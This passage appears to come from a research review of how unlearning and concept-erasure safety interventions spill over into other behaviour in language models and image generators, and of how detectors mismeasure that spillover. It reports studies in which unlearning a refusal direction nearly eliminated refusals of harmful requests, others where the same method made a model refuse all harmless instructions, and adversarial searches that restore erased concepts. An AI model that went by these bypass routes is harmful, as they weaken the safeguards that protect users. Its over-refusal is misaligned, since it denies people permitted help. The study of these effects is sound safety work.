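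Unlearning can also change how a model responds to ordinary requests if the retain loss doesn't cover them. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a variant of RMU that adds a chosen vector to the forget text's activations. When they used a refusal direction as the vector, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmless everyday instructions rose from 3.8% to 100%, even though the forget text concerned only hazardous biology and cybersecurity and the retain loss was applied to Wikipedia text. MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, so a test of general knowledge would have missed the change.

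### Damage near and far from the target

Damage usually decreases with distance from the target but doesn't disappear. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately and tested the resulting models on all ten subjects. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B using gradient ascent without a retain set. Gradient ascent trains a model to predict the forget text badly, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

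| Text tested | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Change in accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 times | −9.3 points |
| Same subject | 3.49 times | −3.6 points |
| Other subjects | 2.31 times | −2.9 points |

Accuracy fell almost as much on other subjects as on the rest of the target subject. Much of this damage is probably general drift, which a method with no retain set does little to prevent. Two gentler methods produced the same order of damage but raised perplexity on the forget set by at most 65%.

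*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured distance more finely, using 352,961 questions on Wikipedia topics at increasing distances from hazardous biology. It tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. All eight reduced accuracy most near the target, but also reduced it far away. With some methods, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, while others caused steep losses everywhere. Accuracy still fell much less on topics right next to the hazardous questions than on the questions themselves, so the methods may suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts.

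The pattern of damage depended mostly on the unlearning method. It was nearly identical across the base models that Rinberg and colleagues compared, though they tried RMU on only two of them. Overlap could still be a cause, because models trained on similar text may have similar overlap.

Several studies link damage to overlap. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), unlearning worsened performance on retained examples whose representations were closer to the forget set. Su and colleagues could predict damage before unlearning anything. Their best predictor explained 82% of the variation in damage under gradient ascent in Llama, for subjects left out of the predictor's training. However, it relied mainly on features of the texts and on a separate text encoder, so it shows that similar subjects are damaged together but not that overlap inside Llama is the reason.

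*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scores facts in a forget set by how strongly they are connected to other facts in the model. Before unlearning, the model recalled well-connected facts more easily. Gradient ascent reversed this pattern and made those facts the least likely to survive, perhaps because training on each fact also damaged the weights it shared with others. Under a method that instead overrides the model's answers, they remained the easiest to recall. Overlap may therefore affect unlearning only when the method changes the shared weights.

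### Varying the overlap

Wybitul and colleagues tested cause more directly by training models that differed in how much biology overlapped with everything else. They used selective gradient masking, a technique that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed to confine a subject to a small part of a model. In each layer, it reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the feed-forward block (the part that processes each token separately). It then treats three groups of training text differently:

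- Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, change only the reserved weights.
- For a random 10% of the other articles, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model has to learn to manage without them.
- The remaining articles train the whole model as usual.

Shilov and colleagues then deleted the reserved weights to remove the model's knowledge of biology. This was much harder to undo than RMU. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million after RMU.

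Wybitul and colleagues kept the reserved weights and used masking only to control the overlap. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia text, with masking during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Spreading the masked steps evenly through training would have given them less control over the overlap. Once the reserved weights specialise in biology, they also tend to absorb it from unlabelled text, so even a little masking early on would have produced strong separation.

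To check the separation, the researchers averaged each article's final-layer activations into one vector and compared the vectors for different subjects in three ways. The first measure compares the spread within each subject to the gap between subjects. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of two subjects' vectors after a transformation that makes the comparison sensitive to differences in the shape of their distributions too. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the vectors onto 512 random directions and calculates how far one subject's vectors would have to move along each direction to match the other's.

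On all three measures, biology moved away from the retained subjects as masking increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of two groups of three models than of six evenly spaced levels. Retained and adjacent subjects also moved apart, but a quarter to a third as much.

The researchers then unlearned biology from every model with RMU and two other methods. Weighted gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting biology text, especially where it was most confident, while also training it on retain text. Weight divergence regularisation trains the model on retain text while pushing its weights away from their original values. It doesn't use the forget set, so the model loses whatever the retain text doesn't reinforce.

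The models were compared when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, making perplexity about 1.5 times as high. The table shows how much more the least separated model was damaged than the most separated ones.

| Unlearning method | Retained subjects | Adjacent subjects (medicine, chemistry, earth science) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times, with overlapping margins of error | Slightly more, with overlapping margins of error |
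| RMU | About 4 times | No clear difference |

The result for weighted gradient ascent is the most convincing, because the models fell into the same two groups as in the overlap measurements, and the pattern also held for adjacent subjects, which the retain set did not protect. The RMU result is weaker because RMU did so little damage to retained subjects that the fourfold difference is between two very small losses. The model with 20% masking also did about as well as the most separated models, although its measured overlap was high.

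### Was overlap the cause?

This is better evidence than a correlation between closeness and damage, because subjects such as medicine and history differ in vocabulary and subject matter as well as in their overlap with biology. Wybitul and colleagues compared the same retained subjects across models, using the same forget set and methods, so differences between the texts can't explain why some models lost less.

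Masking separates activations, but it is also designed to concentrate biology in a few weights, and unlearning may cause less damage because it can target those weights. Masking also keeps biology from shaping most of the weights that other subjects use, so the result could reflect either overlapping directions or shared gradients. One could test whether the location of biology in the weights matters by preventing the unlearning methods from changing the reserved weights. If the separated models still lost less, location would be a less likely explanation.

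The researchers also trained only one model at each level of masking. The margins of error come from five unlearning runs per setting, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the six models were retrained. The models are tiny by current standards and learned only from an encyclopedia. Biology and history are also broad subjects with distinctive vocabularies, which is another reason the result may not carry over to harm categories or refusals.

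### From biology to cybersecurity, chemistry and refusal

There is very little published evidence on whether unlearning one kind of hazardous knowledge affects another. Researchers often unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, or unlearn them separately but test the model only on harmless subjects. The most direct comparison is in an appendix to Feng and colleagues' paper. They used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the model less likely to produce the answers in the forget set, to unlearn biology in one copy of Zephyr-7B and cybersecurity in another. They used RMU to unlearn both in a third copy.

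To measure how easily each model could still produce the answers, they divided each answer's length by the length of the shortest prompt they could find that produced it exactly. A higher ratio means the knowledge is easier to extract. The table gives medians.

| Knowledge tested | Original model | NPO on biology | NPO on cybersecurity | RMU on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.50 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
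| Cybersecurity | 3.00 | 2.10 | 2.75 | 1.83 |
| Chemistry | 1.67 | 1.57 | 1.63 | 1.67 |

Unlearning biology reduced the figure for cybersecurity by 30%, nearly as much as the 37% reduction for biology. Unlearning cybersecurity reduced the figure for biology more than the one for cybersecurity. At face value, NPO caused substantial spillover in both directions, while RMU did not affect chemistry. But each result comes from a single model, and the medians may exaggerate the effect. At the 60th percentile, unlearning biology lowered the cybersecurity figure only from 3.00 to 2.70. The chemistry figure also started much lower, so it had less room to fall.

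Any test for spillover needs a check for general drift. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), using RMU to unlearn either biology or cybersecurity reduced MMLU accuracy from 57.7% to 23.0%, which is no better than guessing. After unlearning cybersecurity, the RMU and gradient ascent models had identical scores on all three tests, probably because both chose the same letter every time. A model in this state would seem to have forgotten chemistry too. The paper's own method brought accuracy on hazardous knowledge close to chance while keeping MMLU accuracy above 56%, so a model unlearned that way would be much better suited to testing spillover.

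Another option is to build the separation into the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) trains models with a separate module for each of four dual-use subjects, including virology, nuclear technology and cybersecurity. Researchers can then remove one subject at a time and test the others.

The evidence on refusal is also limited. Dang and colleagues used a random vector to unlearn biology and cybersecurity in Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. Hazardous knowledge fell substantially in both models, while refusals of harmless instructions rose by only one percentage point in each, so unlearning need not make a model much more likely to refuse them.

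They measured refusals of harmful requests only with another variant, which removes a direction from the forget text's activations. When they removed a random direction, refusals fell from 90.3% to 82.7% in Zephyr and didn't change in Llama, but neither model forgot much, so this is weak evidence about the effect of successful unlearning. Removing the refusal direction did reduce hazardous knowledge, and Llama's refusals fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. Mushtaq and colleagues unlearned refusal instead of knowledge and showed that unlearning it in one category can lower it in others, but their refusal scores don't measure whether the model's hazardous knowledge changed.

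## Erasing concepts from image generators

Spillover is easier to recognise in an image generator than in a language model's refusals. After erasing horses, for example, a researcher can look at whether the generator still draws donkeys. Research on image generators has also produced a theorem about how much damage overlap between concepts must cause. But most of the experiments erase objects such as horses or churches, and few test whether suppressing one harmful concept also suppresses another.

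### How a prompt becomes a picture

A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of embeddings, one for each token. The generator starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of about 50 steps. At every step, cross-attention layers match the embeddings to regions of the unfinished picture. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that these layers multiply each embedding by two weight matrices. One produces a key, which guides where the concept appears, and the other produces a value, which supplies what to draw there.

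Many erasure methods edit these matrices. UCE, for example, can make the word "nudity" produce the same output as an empty prompt. Suppose the embeddings for "horse" and "donkey", $e$ and $n$, have length one and a cosine of 0.8. To subtract a vector $v$ from the output for "horse", the smallest possible change to the weights is $\Delta W = -v\,e^{\top}$. The output for "donkey" then changes by

$$\Delta W\, n = -(e \cdot n)\,v = -0.8\,v$$

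Erasing "horse" also changes the output for "donkey", by 80% as much. Wei and colleagues reduce this problem by restricting the edit to directions perpendicular to a set of embeddings they want to preserve. If "donkey" is in the set, its output stays the same, but the edit can use only the part of "horse" that "donkey" lacks, which has length 0.6. The change to the weights must therefore be 1.67 times as large to have the same effect on "horse", and it may disturb concepts outside the set. Retain sets in language models have the same weakness.

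Other methods retrain the generator. ESD, from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), trains it to do the opposite of what the target's name would normally cause at each step. One version changes only the cross-attention layers, so it mainly affects prompts that name the target. Another changes the remaining layers, which also suppresses the target when the prompt doesn't name it.

### Damage to related concepts

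Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts. They erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion, then prompted it for related concepts that should have been unaffected. They used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to check whether each picture matched its prompt. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on the related concepts for three of the five erasure methods.

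| Relation to the erased concept | Example | Original model | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks similar | Cat and tiger | 85.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar artistic style | Van Gogh and Cézanne | 69.0% | 49.2% | 27.4% | 22.8% |
| Same broader category | Goldfish and koi | 92.1% | 66.9% | 60.1% | 36.7% |
| Often mentioned together | Sun and moon | 88.5% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 57.5% |

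UCE preserved similar-looking objects much better, scoring 82.7%, but CLIP still recognised the erased object in 42% of the pictures that should not have contained it, compared with 8% for Receler.

Erasure damaged concepts that people mention with the target about as much as concepts that look like it, or more. This fits the idea from the second section that concepts can overlap because they occur together in the training data. But every concept in the comparison is related to the target, so the table can't show how much of the damage is general drift.

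In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,056 test prompts that describe 79 everyday objects in various sizes, colours and materials, such as "a small red metallic chair". After they erased "red car", the model had trouble drawing a red bus. Erasing "car", however, did not reliably remove red cars.

Across six methods, accuracy on everything other than the target fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, and it fell most for the concepts closest to the target. Three other detectors gave figures within about three points of CLIP's, so detector error is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

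Attributes also moved to the wrong object. When the prompt asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, a model with couches erased could draw a blue plant. Saha and colleagues found more of this leakage after erasure, ranging from 17% to 26% across the methods. This may be because the word "blue" still influences the picture after the couch is erased. If so, erasing a harmful object might move attributes such as blood or nudity to something else in the scene, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

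### A lower bound on the damage

*You Can't Have It Both Ways*, the source of the horse example in the first section, argues that some damage to related concepts is unavoidable. It considers the cross-attention activations that prompts produce at one layer, halfway through removing the noise. The activations for the target, with a small margin around each, form a region $R_u$, and those for every other concept $c$ form a region $R_c$. The overlap coefficient is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

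$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\left(R_u \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c\right)}{\mathrm{vol}(R_u)}$$

Nobody can compute these volumes directly in so many dimensions, so the researchers estimated $\kappa$ from 50 prompts per concept. They took the typical distance between two of the target's activations, then counted how many target activations lay within that distance of an activation for some related concept. For horses, $\kappa$ was 0.81, and mares alone accounted for 0.78. For castles it was 0.27, although castles had six related concepts, including palaces and cathedrals.

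The theorem states that

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, across all prompts, of producing the target after erasure. $\gamma$ is the developer's limit on the average distance that erasure may move the activations for prompts about other concepts. $L$ is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change when an activation moves by one unit.

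The proof takes three steps:

1. Before erasure, a horse prompt produces a horse, and afterwards it does so with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The probability has fallen by at least $1 - \varepsilon$, so the activation must have moved by at least $(1 - \varepsilon)/L$.
2. The proof assumes that erasure moves everything in the horse region at least this far, including activations that came from prompts about donkeys.
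3. It also assumes that at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the prompts about other concepts land in the shared part of the region. Multiplying this fraction by the minimum movement gives the bound.

To estimate $L$, the researchers compared hundreds of pairs of prompts and found that the probability never changed by more than 0.174 per unit. For erasure to leave at most a 5% chance of a horse, each horse activation must move by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5 units. With $\kappa$ at 0.81, activations for other concepts must move by at least 4.4 units on average. For castles, the minimum is 1.5 units.

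The assumption in the third step is doubtful because $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, while the proof requires a share of the other concepts' prompts. The paper's main vocabulary contains 64 concepts besides horses, and only seven of them count as related to horses. If every prompt about those seven landed in the horse region and no others did, the fraction would be 11% and the minimum average movement would be about 0.6 units instead of 4.4. The bound is more plausible if the average includes only related concepts, although the fraction still needn't equal $\kappa$. The qualitative conclusion is safer, because if some prompts about donkeys produce activations in the horse region and erasure has to move everything in that region, it will move those activations too.

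Erasure can also avoid the bound by acting on a different part of the system. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker turns explicit pictures black without moving any of the activations that produced them. One method in the study, SEOT, adjusts the text embeddings while the model runs. It removed castles from 98% of the pictures whose prompts named them, but caused no measurable movement at one of the layers tested.

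### How thirteen methods compare

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* tests thirteen erasure methods on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. It uses CLIP to check images generated from prompts that name the target, prompts that only hint at it, and prompts for related and unrelated concepts. The last two columns show how much of the original model's accuracy remained.

| Method | Target removed when named | Target drawn from hints | Related concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
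|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEOT | 83% | 25% | 85% | 99% |
| UCE | 81% | 11% | 89% | 99% |
| AdvUnlearn | 99% | 9% | 72% | 99% |
| SLD | 100% | 1% | 59% | 89% |
| STEREO | 100% | 4% | 18% | 71% |

No method averaged more than 90% removal while keeping more than 80% of the related concepts. STEREO damaged related concepts the most. It searches for embeddings that could bring the target back, then suppresses everything along those directions. Indirect prompts can still produce more of the target after the gentler methods are used.

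The theorem also predicts that damage should increase with $\kappa$, and STEREO's results follow the predicted order:

| Erased concept | $\kappa$ | Related concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept | Movement of related activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32% | 96% | 76 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 28% | 90% | 234 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 15% | 27% | 233 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 14% | 77% | 241 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 2% | 64% | 257 |

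The last column is the best evidence for the theorem, since the movement is almost proportional to $\kappa$. (The researchers measured the movement at a different layer and without averaging over the picture, so the units differ from those in the worked example.) But the four animals have similar values of $\kappa$, so the result depends heavily on castles. Some of the damage is also general drift, since the model with horses erased lost most of its ability to draw even unrelated things, such as cacti and jellyfish.

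How far the activations move is a poor guide to how much the pictures change. ESD moved the activations for concepts related to dogs by 235 units, nearly as far as STEREO did, but kept 94% of those concepts. STEREO moved the activations for concepts related to castles by only 76 units and kept 32%. The theorem allows this because $L$ limits how much a picture can change for a given movement, but a large movement may change very little. The bound therefore guarantees that activations will move, but it doesn't directly predict how often the model will fail to draw a donkey.

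The measured damage also depends on which related concepts are tested. The five for dogs are puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, which are all dogs. A model that has lost the concept of a dog should fail to draw them, but this test counts each failure as damage. EraseBench instead treats "kitten" as part of what erasing cats should remove. $\kappa$ is probably highest where the related concepts are kinds of the target, so the steep rise in damage from castles to dogs may partly reflect correct erasure. This can't explain all of the damage, because STEREO also damaged images of donkeys and zebras when it erased horses.

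The researchers later tested four methods on five more targets: snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars. As $\kappa$ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, the average share of related concepts kept fell only from 65% to 59%. The direction fits the theorem, but the effect is small. $\kappa$ may still be useful as a warning. In the paper's reported results for individual targets, methods achieved over 90% removal while keeping over 80% of related concepts only for castles and snakes, the two targets with the lowest $\kappa$.

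### Is the text encoder to blame?

If "horse" and "donkey" have similar text embeddings, every later layer receives similar inputs for them, so an edit to one could easily affect the other. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* therefore applies its overlap measure to two kinds of text encoder. In the CLIP embeddings of SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, nine of ten concepts overlapped completely with others in the set. In T5, the encoder whose token embeddings guide the newer generator FLUX, none of five concepts overlapped with any related concept at any of the four layers tested.

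Spillover also occurred in FLUX, which should not have happened if overlapping text embeddings were necessary for it. After the researchers used ESD to erase dogs, cats and castles from FLUX, the model kept only 36% to 41% of related concepts, compared with 95% to 99% of unrelated ones. The results for dogs can be compared across all three generators, because ESD removed dogs about equally well from each.

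| Generator | Dogs removed when named | Related concepts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 75% | 94% |
| SDXL | 77% | 77% |
| FLUX | 78% | 36% |

The generator with no measured overlap in its text embeddings was damaged the most. Spillover therefore doesn't require such overlap, and switching to a different encoder wouldn't be enough to prevent it. The ranking of generators by damage is less informative, because the researchers had to adapt ESD to each one, using different layers, training lengths and strengths.

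Results from SDXL also suggest that concepts can overlap in the text embeddings without overlapping elsewhere in the generator. Of the nine concepts that overlapped in SDXL's CLIP embeddings, only horses, dogs and cars also overlapped in its cross-attention activations.

However, these results don't fully rule out the text embeddings as a cause of the damage. An overlap of zero means that the activations for two concepts form separate clusters, but the clusters can still point in similar directions. In T5, the nearest concept to "dog" was still "puppy", and the nearest to "castle" was "palace". In the earlier example, an edit to "horse" changed "donkey" because their cosine was 0.8, and this would happen whether or not the clusters overlapped. The CLIP and T5 figures also come from different sets of candidate concepts. Comparing the cosines between embeddings with the damage to each concept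 would be a more direct test.

It is also unclear where in FLUX the damage arises. The researchers tried to measure how much concepts overlap inside the generator, but the score was close to 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots, so it couldn't distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones. ESD edited weights on the image side of FLUX but not on the text side. Dogs and their relatives may share visual features on the image side, such as fur and four legs, but no experiment has tested this.

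### Damage to distant concepts

Erasure can also damage things that have little to do with the target. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, an image classifier's accuracy on images of the other nine fell from 78% to 63%. Erasing French horns lowered it from 76% to 49%, although the other objects included garbage trucks, golf balls and a breed of dog. Erasing churches lowered it by only seven points, but that edit also failed to remove most of the churches.

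More selective methods do less damage. When Wei and colleagues erased the tench, a freshwater fish, detection of churches and cassette players each fell by 11%, while detection of parachutes and dogs fell by 3%. They suggest that the edit suppressed repetitive textures as well as the fish. All but one of the figures in their results are close to multiples of 1/36, so each 11% drop is probably a difference of only four pictures out of 36.

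In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) link damage to unrelated concepts with how thoroughly a method erases its target. They suggest that some methods only steer the model away from a concept, while others make the model less able to generate it. To tell these apart, they searched for an artificial input that would bring the target back. After UCE, the search succeeded 71% of the time, and accuracy on unrelated concepts was 75%. After STEREO, the search succeeded 6% of the time, but accuracy on unrelated concepts was 53%. Simple gradient ascent produced almost the same trade-off as STEREO.

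Erasing one object damages so many unrelated ones that general drift in the model is a more likely cause than overlap between neighbouring concepts. This drift complicates any test for spillover between harms, because a model that draws everything badly will also draw less violence.

### From nudity to violence, hate and self-harm

The most direct published test of spillover between harms is in an appendix to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. The researchers erased only "nudity" from Stable Diffusion, at three strengths, then ran prompts from I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The table gives the proportion of pictures that their detectors flagged.

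| Category of prompt | Original model | Weak erasure of nudity | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 16% | 12% | 8% |
| Harassment | 34% | 16% | 18% | 15% |
| Hate | 40% | 25% | 19% | 13% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 32% | 24% | 18% |
| Shocking | 52% | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Violence | 43% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 29% | 19% | 16% |

Suppressing nudity lowers the scores for every other harm, but those scores don't measure each harm separately. The researchers counted a picture if it was flagged by either NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, or Q16, which detects inappropriate content of any kind, so a picture counted in the violence row needn't be violent. If a prompt in the hate category had originally produced a nude figure, removing the nudity would lower the hate score even if the model could still draw hateful pictures.

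Such mixtures are common enough to matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had three people label 8,015 Stable Diffusion pictures, most of them generated from I2P prompts. They marked 16% as showing nudity, 11% violence and 22% horror, but only 42% as unsafe overall. Between 7% and 15% of the unsafe pictures must therefore have shown more than one of these themes. I2P's original category labels were also inconsistent.

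General drift probably accounts for part of the effect at higher strengths. The same weak, medium and strong edits reduced accuracy on ordinary objects, such as churches and golf balls, by 7%, 14% and 34%. Strong erasure lowered the violence score by about 40%, not much more than the 34% drop for ordinary objects. At the weakest setting, the violence score fell by 14% and the hate score by 38%. The drop for hate is too large to attribute to drift when object accuracy fell by only 7%, but it could easily come from nudity in the pictures.

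Restricting the edit to cross-attention made it more selective. At medium strength, it reduced the score for sexual prompts from 35% to 23% but the score for violence only from 43% to 41%. Suppressing nudity can therefore have little effect on violence, although this edit also removed less nudity.

Later studies trained a separate safeguard for each harm. *AlignGuard* (2024) describes small add-ons to a generator's weights, one for each of seven harm categories. Each add-on reduced inappropriate pictures in all seven categories, and an add-on trained for one category often reduced them in another by more than that category's own add-on did. With the self-harm add-on, the rate of inappropriate pictures was 25% for self-harm and between 21% and 26% for the other categories, so the add-on was hardly selective. The researchers attribute this to shared visual content, such as the blood that often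 appears in pictures of both violence and self-harm. If they are right, explaining the overlap doesn't require a general representation of harm.

*PromptGuard* (2025) found larger differences between categories. Its safeguards are learned embeddings that developers add to the prompt, with a separate embedding for each of sexual, violent, political and disturbing content. Safeguards trained on other categories worked best on disturbing pictures and worst on political ones. This also fits the idea of shared visual content, because a disturbing picture may well contain violence, while a political one may contain nothing that looks harmful.

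Steering a model during image generation can be even more selective. In *When Safety Collides* (2026), steering away from "hate" suppressed sexual images much less than steering away from "sexual" did. Steering away from many categories at once also worked less well than steering away from only the relevant one. If all harms shared one visual direction, the choice of category should have made little difference.

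*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports evidence that visual safety cues carry over between categories of harm in diffusion transformers, a newer type of image generator. It also notes that measured rates of harm in rare or subjective categories may be low only because the detectors miss it.

A clearer test would use a separate detector for each harm and exclude prompts that produced nudity in the original model. It would also compare the edited model with one from which something harmless, such as French horns, had been erased, and whose ability to generate ordinary objects had been damaged equally. Chen and colleagues already have much of what this test needs. They erased nudity, violence and horror separately with 13 methods and used a detector that can identify each theme, but they scored each edited model only on the theme they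 had tried to erase from it.

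## When the measuring instrument produces the spillover

Almost every result so far depends on a detector, and detectors make two kinds of error. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share $p$ of requests. A detector catches a share $s$ of the harmful answers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The rate it reports is

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

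If $p$ is 0.10, $s$ is 0.90 and $f$ is 0.02, the detector flags 10.8% of answers as harmful. If an intervention raises $f$ to 0.12 and changes nothing else, the detector flags 19.8%. A researcher who assumed that the error rates had stayed the same would conclude that harmful answers had risen from 10% to about 20%.

A drop in sensitivity can instead make harm appear to fall. If harmful answers become harder to recognise and $s$ falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the reported rate falls from 10.8% to 6.8%, although the model is as harmful as before.

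False positives matter most when harm is rare. If only 1% of answers are harmful, a detector with the original error rates flags 2.9% of answers, and about two-thirds of those are harmless. Successful suppression makes harm rare, so many of the answers the detector still flags may be harmless. Error rates also differ between categories, so an intervention that changes the style of all answers equally could look like spillover into only one category.

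### Models that answer with one letter

An intervention can change $f$ by changing how a model writes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues came across the one-letter answers mentioned in the first section while studying how ordinary fine-tuning affects safety. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five harmless datasets:

- general instructions
- school maths problems
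- science questions with worked reasoning
- multiple-choice science questions
- yes-or-no questions about a passage

They used LoRA with four settings and saved each model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 400 fine-tuned versions. They tested these on 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks and scored the answers with Llama Guard 3.

The one-letter answers that Llama Guard marked as unsafe came from models trained on the multiple-choice questions, where every answer is a single letter. Llama Guard also marked as unsafe a reply of "FALSE" that a Llama model trained on the yes-or-no questions gave to someone who wanted help destroying evidence of a murder. Such exchanges are probably unlike anything in Llama Guard's training data, so its labels may have depended more on the request than on the answer.

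The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard flagged after multiple-choice training. SafeLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the weight changes to preserve the effects of safety training.

| Model | Before training | After LoRA | After SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.4% | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama-8B | 5.1% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-4B | 27.0% | 48.7% | 5.8% |
| Qwen-8B | 6.8% | 35.8% | 18.6% |

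Llama Guard's results may overstate both the harm caused by harmless science questions and the benefit of SafeLoRA. They imply that the questions made Qwen-8B five times as harmful and that SafeLoRA prevented more than half of the damage, but a one-letter answer gives no help with a crime. If Qwen-4B had answered every prompt with one letter, $p$ would have been 0 and the whole 48.7% would have been false positives. SafeLoRA also kept the Llama models' answers more coherent. If it did the same for Qwen, some of its apparent benefit came from producing text that Llama Guard could classify.

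Across versions of Qwen-4B, Llama Guard measured more harm when the answers had higher perplexity, meaning they were harder for another language model to predict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. This would catch many broken answers, but probably not all. For example, the pruned Qwen-14B model produced a long run of one repeated letter, which is easy to predict and could get a low perplexity.

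The choice of detector also mattered for models trained on general instructions, whose answers were less likely to be incoherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored these answers with a second classifier, from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, which detects whether an answer complies with the request. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, because a model can respond safely without refusing. In Llama-1B, harmfulness often fell during training while compliance rose. Even if both classifiers were accurate, a researcher could conclude that this model had become safer or that its safeguards had weakened, depending on which classifier they used.

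Results also varied with the source of the prompts. After training on maths problems, Llama-8B was much less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench prompts but more harmful on a set of clearly harmful prompts from another benchmark, BeaverTails. This is a problem for studies of spillover because researchers often take different categories from different benchmarks, as Mushtaq and colleagues did. An apparent difference between cybersecurity and bias may be partly due to the different collections of prompts.

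### Phrase lists, safety classifiers and language-model judges

Phrase lists can wrongly count answers as refusals, and they can also miss real refusals. The Qwen-14B model that Orgad and colleagues pruned often apologised before answering harmless financial questions, so a list that included "I'm sorry" would have counted those answers as refusals. Mushtaq and colleagues' Qwen model had begun to refuse in computer code. When asked about putting a fork in a wall socket, it responded with a web server's "Forbidden" error page, which few phrase lists would count as a refusal.

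Safety classifiers can give opposite results on whether harm has risen or fallen. Llama Guard marks many incoherent answers as unsafe, whereas StrongREJECT gives them low harm scores. If pruning malware weights made a model incoherent on hate-speech prompts, hate speech might appear to increase under Llama Guard and decrease under StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT result would be closer to the truth, but the score alone wouldn't show whether the model had become safe or incoherent.

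A language-model judge can assess a whole answer, but its scores depend on the definition in its instructions. Mushtaq and colleagues told their judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to count a harmless answer to a harmful request as a refusal, so a model that stopped refusing and gave safe advice instead would keep the same score. A meaningless answer would pass their separate test for bias and toxicity but might not count as a refusal in the other categories. A loss of coherence could therefore lower some scores and leave others unchanged.

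Judges can also confuse neighbouring categories. A blunt answer might seem both less agreeable and less caring, even if the training changed only its tone. Hunter and colleagues tried to limit this problem before running their experiments on 24 traits. For each test question, they had one answer that showed the trait strongly and one that showed it weakly, and they scored both on every other trait. If the two answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait, they dropped or rewrote the question. This reduces the overlap between traits but doesn't eliminate it, because they kept questions whose answers differed too much on only one unintended trait.

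They also had a second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescore 1,200 of the responses. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 overall and between 0.69 and 0.95 for individual traits, so random scoring errors are unlikely to explain their main results. But both judges were language models with the same instructions, so they may share some errors. The rank correlation would also be the same if one judge had scored every answer ten points higher.

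Hunter and colleagues' main judge first discards any response that provides no evidence about the trait. This is sensible but could introduce another error. If training makes a model answer half the questions irrelevantly, the score describes only the other half. Reporting how many responses the judge discarded from each model would show whether this happened.

Language models can also mislabel the prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort prompts by whether the user's intent was innocent, ambiguous or harmful. They checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with 78. If labels for harm categories were equally unreliable, many prompts would count towards the wrong category, and some direct effects of an intervention would look like spillover.

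### Nudity detectors and other image classifiers

NudeNet, the usual detector for exposed body parts, can make many mistakes on pictures from edited generators. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion, then attacked the edited model by searching for prompts that would bring the concept back. NudeNet flagged 36 of the 118 cases, but a stricter check found no recognisable nudity in any of them. Blurred pictures, men's chests, clothed people, armour and puppets had all triggered NudeNet. If erasure replaces nudity with this kind of content, it raises the detector's false-positive rate.

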